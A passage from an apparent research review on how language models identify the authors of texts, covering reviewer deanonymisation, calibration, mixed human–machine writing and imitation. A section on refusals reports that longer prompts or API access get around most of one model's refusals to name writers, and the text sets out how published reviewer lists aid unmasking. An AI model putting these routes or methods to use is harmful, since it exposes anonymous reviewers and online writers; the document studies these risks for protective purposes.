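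None of these tests measures how well a model could name people from style alone. The distinction between style and content hardly matters to someone trying to stay anonymous, since either can expose them. It matters much more when the model's answer is used as evidence, because colleagues often share a subject, opinions and a reading list. A model that relies on content could name the best-known specialist when a less famous colleague wrote the text.

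### How far to trust a confident answer

A model that always names someone will often be wrong, so it helps if its stated confidence shows which answers to believe. The table combines the journal reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments.

| Model | Correct, all answers | Answers with confidence of 25% or more | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
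| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

Fable 5.2's confidence is very informative, although it is too low on average. It gave about a quarter of its answers with at least 25% confidence, and 86.6% of those were correct. They make up about 80% of all its correct answers. Since its overall accuracy was 27%, it must have been right on only about 7% of the rest. An investigator could therefore discard answers below 25% confidence, much as an open-set method answers "none of these".

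Desai and colleagues conclude that the strongest model is hardly ever wrong when it is confident. That seems too strong at a confidence threshold of 25%, where about one name in seven or eight is wrong. Over the roughly 3,100 texts that Fable 5.2 answered, it would have named the wrong person about 100 times. But only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

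Repeating the question is another way to check an answer. When the researchers ran the Reddit test five times, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for 404 of 1,240 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct. A consistent answer is therefore much more reliable than a single one, but it can still be wrong.

### What a list of names adds

ICML published a list of its reviewers, which an author could use to try to unmask one of them. When Desai and colleagues added the list's 3,672 names to the prompt and told Fable 5.2 to choose from them, its accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%.

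Reviewers could opt out of the published list, so only 84.1% of the reviews were by someone on it. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 76.1% of all reviews, or about 90% of those whose writer was on the list. That is a high score for such a long list, especially since the model was given no writing samples. It suggests that Fable 5.2 already had the information to recognise many of the reviewers it couldn't name without the list.

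However, the instruction to choose from the list guaranteed a wrong answer for the 15.9% of reviews written by people who had opted out, because they weren't on it. All closed-set methods have this limitation.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested older models with a much shorter list. Gloire and Mitra gave each model a paper's title and abstract and five names: the paper's last author and four other researchers in the field. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time and Llama 3 70B 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the four other names came from unrelated fields, Qwen's score rose to 69%, which shows how much it relied on subject matter.

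Twenty graduate researchers tried the same task on five papers each and were right 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe the models' result as a nearly fourfold improvement on this, but the comparison is doubtful because the researchers did worse than chance. With 100 judgements, luck would rarely produce a score that low. The wrong candidates may often have been better known than the true author, or the scoring may have counted ties against the participants. It is safer to compare the models with guessing, which they beat by about two to one.

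Gloire and Mitra first let the models name anyone, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Opus 5.5 can now name a co-author from a paper's title and abstract about half the time when it has two guesses, at least in language technology, so attributing papers without a list of candidates appears to be a recent ability.

Gloire and Mitra also found that the true author's seniority made little difference. At a fixed confidence level, the models kept the most published co-author on their shortlist 54% of the time and the least published 52%. The prompt supplied the name, so the models didn't have to recall it, which may explain the apparent conflict with Desai and colleagues' results on familiarity. A list of candidates may therefore most increase the risk of identification for people a model would be unlikely to name on its own.

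### What this means for anonymity

Peer review depends on reviewers being able to criticise a paper without fear of retaliation. Suppose a rejected paper has three reviews, and a model names each reviewer with the 55.5% accuracy that Fable 5.2 reached on the ICML reviews. If its errors are independent, the chance that it names at least one of the three correctly is 1 − 0.445³, or about 91%. The paper's author wouldn't know for certain which names were right, but the model's confidence in each name would help them judge.

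The risk is much lower for people who rarely write in public. Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar. Anyone can roughly gauge their exposure by asking a model to rate how familiar their name or username is. But someone with a low rating could still be identified later, because a newer model may have learned more. An attacker could also add web search and the kind of account matching that Lermen and colleagues used.

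Models seldom refuse to help. Through the API, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on less than 2% of texts, and the other models refused less often. These rates depend heavily on how someone reaches the model. Desai and colleagues showed this with 500 Reddit comments, giving Fable 5.2 either a short question or the detailed prompt from the main tests, through either Claude Code or the API.

| Prompt and route | Refused | Named someone | Named the right account |
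|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, Claude Code | 443 | 34 | 22 |
| Short question, API | 77 | 296 | 157 |
| Detailed prompt, Claude Code | 199 | 291 | 145 |
| Detailed prompt, API | 16 | 480 | 181 |

The first row shows that Fable 5.2 can refuse most such requests, so Anthropic could presumably make it do so more consistently. A longer prompt or a different route now gets around most of the refusals. The model usually refused by citing the harm of naming the wrong person and rarely mentioned the actual writer's privacy. A more accurate model might therefore refuse less often, unless its developer trains it to protect anonymity itself.

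A simpler precaution is for conferences to stop publishing lists of reviewers. Attackers would lose an aid that raised Fable 5.2's accuracy by about 21 percentage points, although they could assemble a rougher list from the names on earlier papers.

### Nobody has tested the whole chain

Fable 5.2 can usually tell human prose from machine prose, name the lab behind much machine text and name many human writers. But Desai and colleagues tested these abilities separately, asking in one prompt whether a person or a model had written the text, in another which model had written it, and in a third which person had. The last two prompts therefore revealed whether the writer was human. Nobody has given a frontier model a mixed collection of human and machine text and measured how often it names the right person or model from the text alone.

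The separate results allow a two-step estimate like the earlier one for 100 people and 12 models, but with measured scores. Let h be the share of human texts in a collection. Let a_H and a_M be the chances of recognising human and machine texts as such, and b_H and b_M the chances of then naming the right writer. If errors in the two steps are independent,

accuracy = h × a_H × b_H + (1 − h) × a_M × b_M.

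The table applies this to Fable 5.2. The first step uses its scores on documents written entirely by humans or entirely by machines. The last column shows the range of possible results if the errors are not independent.

| Text and answer wanted | First step | Second step | Both, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML review, reviewer | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Reddit comment, account | 100% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
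| Machine text, lab | 96.5% | 59.9% | 57.8% | 56.4–59.9% |
| Machine text, exact model | 96.5% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 7.2–10.7% |

In a collection of 700 Reddit comments by people and 300 machine-written texts, the chain would name the right account for about 218 comments and the exact model for about 31 machine texts, an overall accuracy of 25%. Accuracy would be 39% if naming the right lab counted as correct for the machine texts. Almost all the errors would come from the second step. The first step would mistake about ten machine texts for human writing, and the second step might then attribute them to real people.

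The independence assumption makes little difference here because the first step is so accurate. A bigger uncertainty is whether scores from separate tests would hold in one collection. The 100% doesn't guarantee a perfect score on Reddit comments because it comes from 229 human documents, mostly of other kinds. The naming scores come from prompts that gave the model correct information about the type of writer, at least in most cases, whereas a first step that makes mistakes would sometimes give it false information.

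In a sample of 500 journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named a person for 442 when the prompt asked for a human author, even though Pangram labels about half of the full set as AI-generated. Some of those names correctly identified the person who submitted the review, whether or not that person wrote it. But the result shows that a model will usually name a person if the prompt assumes a human author. A single prompt that allowed the answer to be either a person or a model might reduce false attributions to people, and it would be easy to test.

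The chain also handles texts with two contributors badly. If a reviewer drafts an assessment and asks Claude to polish it, the first step will probably label the prose as machine-written, so the second will try to identify a model and never name the reviewer. But the reviewer may be identifiable. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 23.8% of the journal reviews that Pangram labelled as mixed, about half its rate for reviews labelled human.

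## When a model rewrites or imitates a person, can either be named?

If a person drafts a review and Claude polishes it, the text has two contributors, so naming only one is incomplete. Imitation causes a different problem because a text may have only one writer but resemble somebody else's style.

### What a complete answer would name

Many datasets put all jointly written texts in a single class called "mixed". The magazine's film review could have been written in at least five different ways and still get that label.

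| How the review came about | What a complete answer would name |
|---|---|
| Ana drafts it and Claude polishes it | Ana for the ideas and the draft, Claude for the changes, and how extensive they were |
| Claude drafts it and Ana edits it | Claude for the draft, Ana for the changes, and whoever supplied the ideas |
| Ana and Claude write alternate passages | The writer of each passage, and where it begins and ends |
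| Ana has the ideas and Claude finds the words | Ana for the ideas, Claude for the prose |
| Claude has the ideas and Ana finds the words | Claude for the ideas, Ana for the prose |

These cases overlap. If Claude polishes Ana's draft heavily enough, only her ideas are left. A text can also have more than two contributors. Huang and colleagues point out that people may use different models for different sections.

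### Naming the model that helped

*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MixSet, the first dataset devoted to such texts, built from 3,600 short texts. In 2,400 of them, a model had polished, completed or rewritten a person's work. The other 1,200 began as model output. People revised 600 of these, and models revised the other 600 before people reviewed them, so some texts may contain the work of two models and a person.

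Zhang and colleagues tried counting mixed text as machine text and also treating it as a third class, but neither approach identifies the specific person or model involved. The detectors of the time struggled with mixed text, especially when the changes were slight.

Later methods name the model. *DETree* (2025) uses labels that record a text's history, such as "human_polish_Gemini1.5" for a person's text that Gemini 1.5 polished. It arranges the sources in a tree by how similar their texts are, then trains a network to reproduce those similarities in its embeddings.

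*FAID* treats each model family as an author, even when the family only helped a person write. It is trained to make a Gemini text most similar to other Gemini texts, then to texts by other models, then to texts people wrote with Gemini, then to texts people wrote with any model, and least similar to human texts. Two texts that people wrote with the same family should also be more similar than two written with different families.

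On student theses and paper abstracts in English and Vietnamese, the method correctly classified 95.6% of texts as human, machine or collaborative. It identified the source correctly 79.6% of the time when the options were GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and a single human class. Three-way accuracy fell only slightly, to 93.3%, on abstracts involving three new model families, but it fell to 62.8% on a new kind of writing, English exam essays.

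The test set also included few texts that people had edited after a model wrote them. Accuracy was 84.8% on 400 such texts, which five annotators had revised. *FAID* acknowledges that its approach may fail when someone uses different models to draft, rewrite and polish one text, because the result may blend several styles. In the magazine's review, both methods might identify the model that helped, but neither can tell Ana from Ben because both put them in the same class.

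### Finding where the writer changes

When people and models write separate passages, a method can look for the points where one takes over from the other. Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *DAMASHA*, propose a method called Info-Mask for this task, which works in four steps:

1. It measures features around each token, including how predictable the text is, the parts of speech, the punctuation and the variety of vocabulary.
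2. It combines these measurements into one weight per token, which is larger where the style gives more evidence of who wrote it.
3. Two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, represent each token in context, and the weights strengthen or weaken those representations.
4. A final layer, called a conditional random field, labels the whole sequence at once.

The last step chooses the sequence of labels y with the highest total score,

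score(y) = Σ [ e_t(y_t) + a(y_{t−1}, y_t) ],

where e_t measures how well the label "human" or "AI" fits token t, and a rewards or penalises keeping or changing the label from one token to the next. One human-looking word in the middle of a machine passage therefore rarely changes the result, because it would require two switches.

To score the method, Teja and colleagues compared each true AI passage with the passages the method had marked, using

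overlap = tokens in both passages / tokens in either passage.

Suppose Claude wrote words 101 to 200 of a document and the method marks words 131 to 220. The passages share 70 words and together cover 120, so the overlap is 0.58. That counts as a success if the required overlap is 0.3 or 0.5, but not if it is 0.7 or 0.9.

| Method | AI passages found, overlap of at least 0.3 | AI passages found, overlap of at least 0.9 |
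|---|---|---|
| Info-Mask, best version | 45.7% | 37.2% |
| SeqXGPT | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Binoculars | 28.5% | 2.2% |
| GPTZero | 22.3% | 0.8% |

Info-Mask clearly did best, though part of its lead comes from training on the same collection, which Binoculars and GPTZero were not trained on. The style weights add little, since the same pair of language models still found 42% of passages without them at the looser setting.

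The best version labelled 98.3% of individual tokens correctly, even though it missed more than half the passages. This is probably because many of the missed passages were very short, or because scattered errors broke them into fragments. A high token score is therefore poor evidence that a method can find where a contribution begins and ends. But the test was unusually hard, because six of every seven texts contained small distortions meant to mislead detectors.

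Info-Mask labels passages only as human or AI. To name the contributors, an investigator would have to run an attribution method on each passage, and short passages are hard to attribute. If a document has only one human contributor, the investigator could combine all the human passages into a longer sample, and do the same for the model's. Even perfect boundaries between human and AI passages wouldn't help with a polished draft, because the person and the model both contributed to the same sentences.

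### Judging ideas and prose separately

For polished drafts, it is more useful to separate what a text says from how it says it. Desai and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words used to say it. They asked each model to judge ideas and prose separately.

The table shows accuracy on ideas. IdeaLens, from *IdeaLens* (2026), is a detector trained for this task.

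| Ideas by | Prose by | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Model | Person | 98.0% | 64.0% | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| Model | Model | 89.2% | 88.5% | 90.6% | 83.8% |
| Person | Model | 99.3% | 95.9% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| Average | | 96.6% | 87.0% | 79.5% | 86.3% |

Fable 5.2, which averaged 94.4% on prose, got both judgements right for about 91% of documents. GPT-4o managed that for 27%.

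The second row separates the models most, but it is based on very little data. *IdeaLens* used 50 stories that people wrote from outlines by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each story therefore changes a score by two percentage points, and the results may not apply to essays or to ideas from other models.

The source of a text's prose is hardest to identify when a model has put a person's ideas into words. Fable 5.2's accuracy fell to 81.2% in this case. Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose of these texts was 80.3% overall, but only 35.4% when its answer included the argument that a text must be human because it mentioned a date from before language models.

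Old dates could mislead an attribution, because a model can rewrite an old text without changing them. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on prose, no more than when they repeated the question. The dates may therefore have been a justification for verdicts that Opus 5.5 would have reached anyway.

With two correct judgements, the magazine's editor would know that a person had the ideas and a model wrote the prose, but not which person or which model. A natural next step would be to ask separately who had the ideas and which lab's model wrote the prose.

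### Does a person's style survive rewriting?

When a model paraphrases a text repeatedly, its style can quickly replace the original. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to choose among six language models and one human class, then had ChatGPT paraphrase the test texts three times in succession. The title refers to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced.

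When Tripto and colleagues counted the original writer as the right answer, a fine-tuned BERT's macro-F1 fell by 57.1% after one paraphrase, from 0.77 to 0.33, then to 0.31 and 0.29 after the second and third. The classifier mostly attributed the paraphrases to ChatGPT. When they counted ChatGPT as the right answer instead, the first paraphrase lowered the score by only 6.9%.

The paraphrase changed style much more than content. A classifier based on word counts was the weakest before the paraphrase, at 0.61, but scored 0.35 afterward, slightly higher than BERT. Words tied to the subject probably helped, since a paraphrase has to keep many of them.

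Tripto and colleagues argue that who counts as the author depends on the purpose of the attribution. The original author should keep the credit for a scientific paper, where the ideas matter most, but in AI-text detection, substantial paraphrasing should make the model the author. This is sensible when a method can return only one name, but naming both contributors and their roles would make the choice unnecessary.

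The 2023 experiment put all people in one class, so it doesn't measure what happens to an individual's style. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) does, using blogs, emails and other texts. It measures how much evidence of authorship disappears. With the style embedding LUAR, rewriting by a model removed 66.5 points, compared with 15 for ordinary grammar-correction software. Heavier rewriting removed more, and asking the model to preserve the author's voice recovered little. But where the topic was a strong clue to the author, even heavy rewriting removed little of the evidence LUAR could detect.

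A person can also try to put their own style into a model's draft. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* gives two examples. In one, editing moved the draft closer to the participant's unassisted writing, and Pangram rated it less machine-written. In the other, editing brought the draft no closer. Such changes are hard to measure with little text. Given one reference sample from each of 81 participants, LUAR ranked the right person first for 45% of their unassisted texts and in the top eight for 83%.

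### Naming the author of a rewritten text

Frontier models can use content as well as style, so they should lose less accuracy when another model changes the wording. To test this, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, keeping the meaning but making the author's style less identifiable, and averaged the results. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 then named the right person.

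| Texts | Original | After rewriting | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' conference reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Published journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 81% |
| Papers on language technology | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

Papers lost the least, as one would expect, because a full paper contains methods, arguments and citations that a rewrite has to preserve. The large drop for conference reviews is harder to interpret because only six people wrote them.

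Rewriting offers the least protection to the authors most familiar to a model, and well-known authors remained recognisable. For 34 of the stories, Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the author. It named the author for 32 of these before they were rewritten and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

The drop is much larger for the journal reviews that Pangram labels as AI-written. The models named their authors only 1% to 4% of the time. Opus 5.5 did so 2.0% of the time, compared with 32.4% for reviews labelled human.

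Rewriting alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Among journal reviews that Pangram didn't label as AI, Argon's rewrites lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy from 35.8% to about 24.7%, roughly 69% of the original. If the AI-labelled reviews were ordinary human reviews that a model had reworded in the same way, Opus 5.5 should have named about 22% of the reviewers (0.69 × 32.4%), not 2%.

One explanation is that the model supplied much of the assessment as well as the wording, leaving little of the reviewer's own thinking to recognise. Another is that less prominent reviewers use AI more, and Opus 5.5 would rarely have recognised them anyway. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing AI-labelled reviews with earlier reviews by the same people.

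### Imitating people from samples

A model that rewrites a text usually moves it towards the model's own style, whereas a model imitating a person tries to match that person's style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could imitate 400 everyday authors. They gave each model five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, then asked it to write that text in the author's style.

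Trained classifiers then predicted the author of each imitation. The table's first three columns show how often the target author was among a classifier's top five predictions, averaged over two classifiers.

| Genre and number of authors | Author's real texts | Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, summary only | Imitations from samples that GPTZero labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
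| News, 50 | 95% | 92% | 88% | 20% |
| Email, 150 | 80% | 60% | 29% | 54% |
| Reddit, 100 | 90% | 36% | 19% | 21% |
| Blogs, 100 | 96% | 44% | 20% | 19% |

The high score on news is weak evidence of imitation, because the model still scored 88% without seeing any of the journalist's writing (third column). The classifiers must therefore have relied largely on subject matter, and Wang and colleagues suggest that each journalist covered distinct topics. On blogs and Reddit, writing samples roughly doubled the score but left it far below the score for real texts. Giving the models up to ten samples hardly helped.

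All six models are now old, but most of the newer ones that Gupta and Ishihara tested on Amazon reviewers were poor imitators too.

### Imitating people from memory

Opus 5.5 can sometimes imitate a person without samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave it the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the discussion group each one used, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then gave the comments back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written them. The table shows how many accounts it named from at least one of the two imitations.

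| Type of account | Accounts | Named from an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified from real comments | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

So Opus 5.5 imitated people much more recognisably when it could recognise their real writing. Knowing of an account wasn't enough (second row). This suggests that the same learned information supports both recognition and imitation.

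The main weakness of the test is that Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations. If it wrongly associates an account with long, sarcastic openings, it could write a comment with such an opening and then attribute it to that account, although nobody who knew the user would be fooled. The result shows that Opus 5.5 is consistent, but not that its imitations are accurate. A different model or a style embedding that compared the imitations with the user's real comments would be a better judge, and so would people who know the user's writing.

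The discussion group could also have helped Opus 5.5 guess the name. If a group is small and the account is one of only a few there that the model can name, the subject of a comment may be enough to guess who wrote it.

### Does a style still identify a person?

Even with a biased judge, the experiment weakens the evidence an investigator gets by asking Opus 5.5 who wrote a disputed comment. If Opus 5.5 names one of the 166 accounts, that user may have written the comment, or somebody may have asked Opus 5.5 to imitate that user.

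Opus 5.5 named the target from between 22% and 45% of the individual imitations of these accounts, depending on how often both imitations of the same account succeeded. It can name the right user from real comments at most 100% of the time, so its naming a user favors that user over an imitation by Opus 5.5 by a likelihood ratio of at most about 1/0.22, or 4.5. The same answer could favor the user over an ordinary stranger much more strongly, because a stranger's comments would rarely lead Opus 5.5 to that particular name.

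Style can therefore still distinguish a person from others who write in their own way, but it is weaker evidence if somebody had a reason to imitate that person. Forensic methods may do better, as they rejected most of GPT-4o's imitations in Zeng and Nini's tests. An investigator can also check whether the prose is machine-written before asking whose style it resembles. GPTZero labelled most of the 2025 imitations as AI, but more than half of Gemini's emails as human.

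A "machine" result wouldn't show who had prompted the model, as in the earlier example of a threatening letter. A "human" result wouldn't rule out imitation either, since a person can edit a model's draft or copy someone's style without using one.
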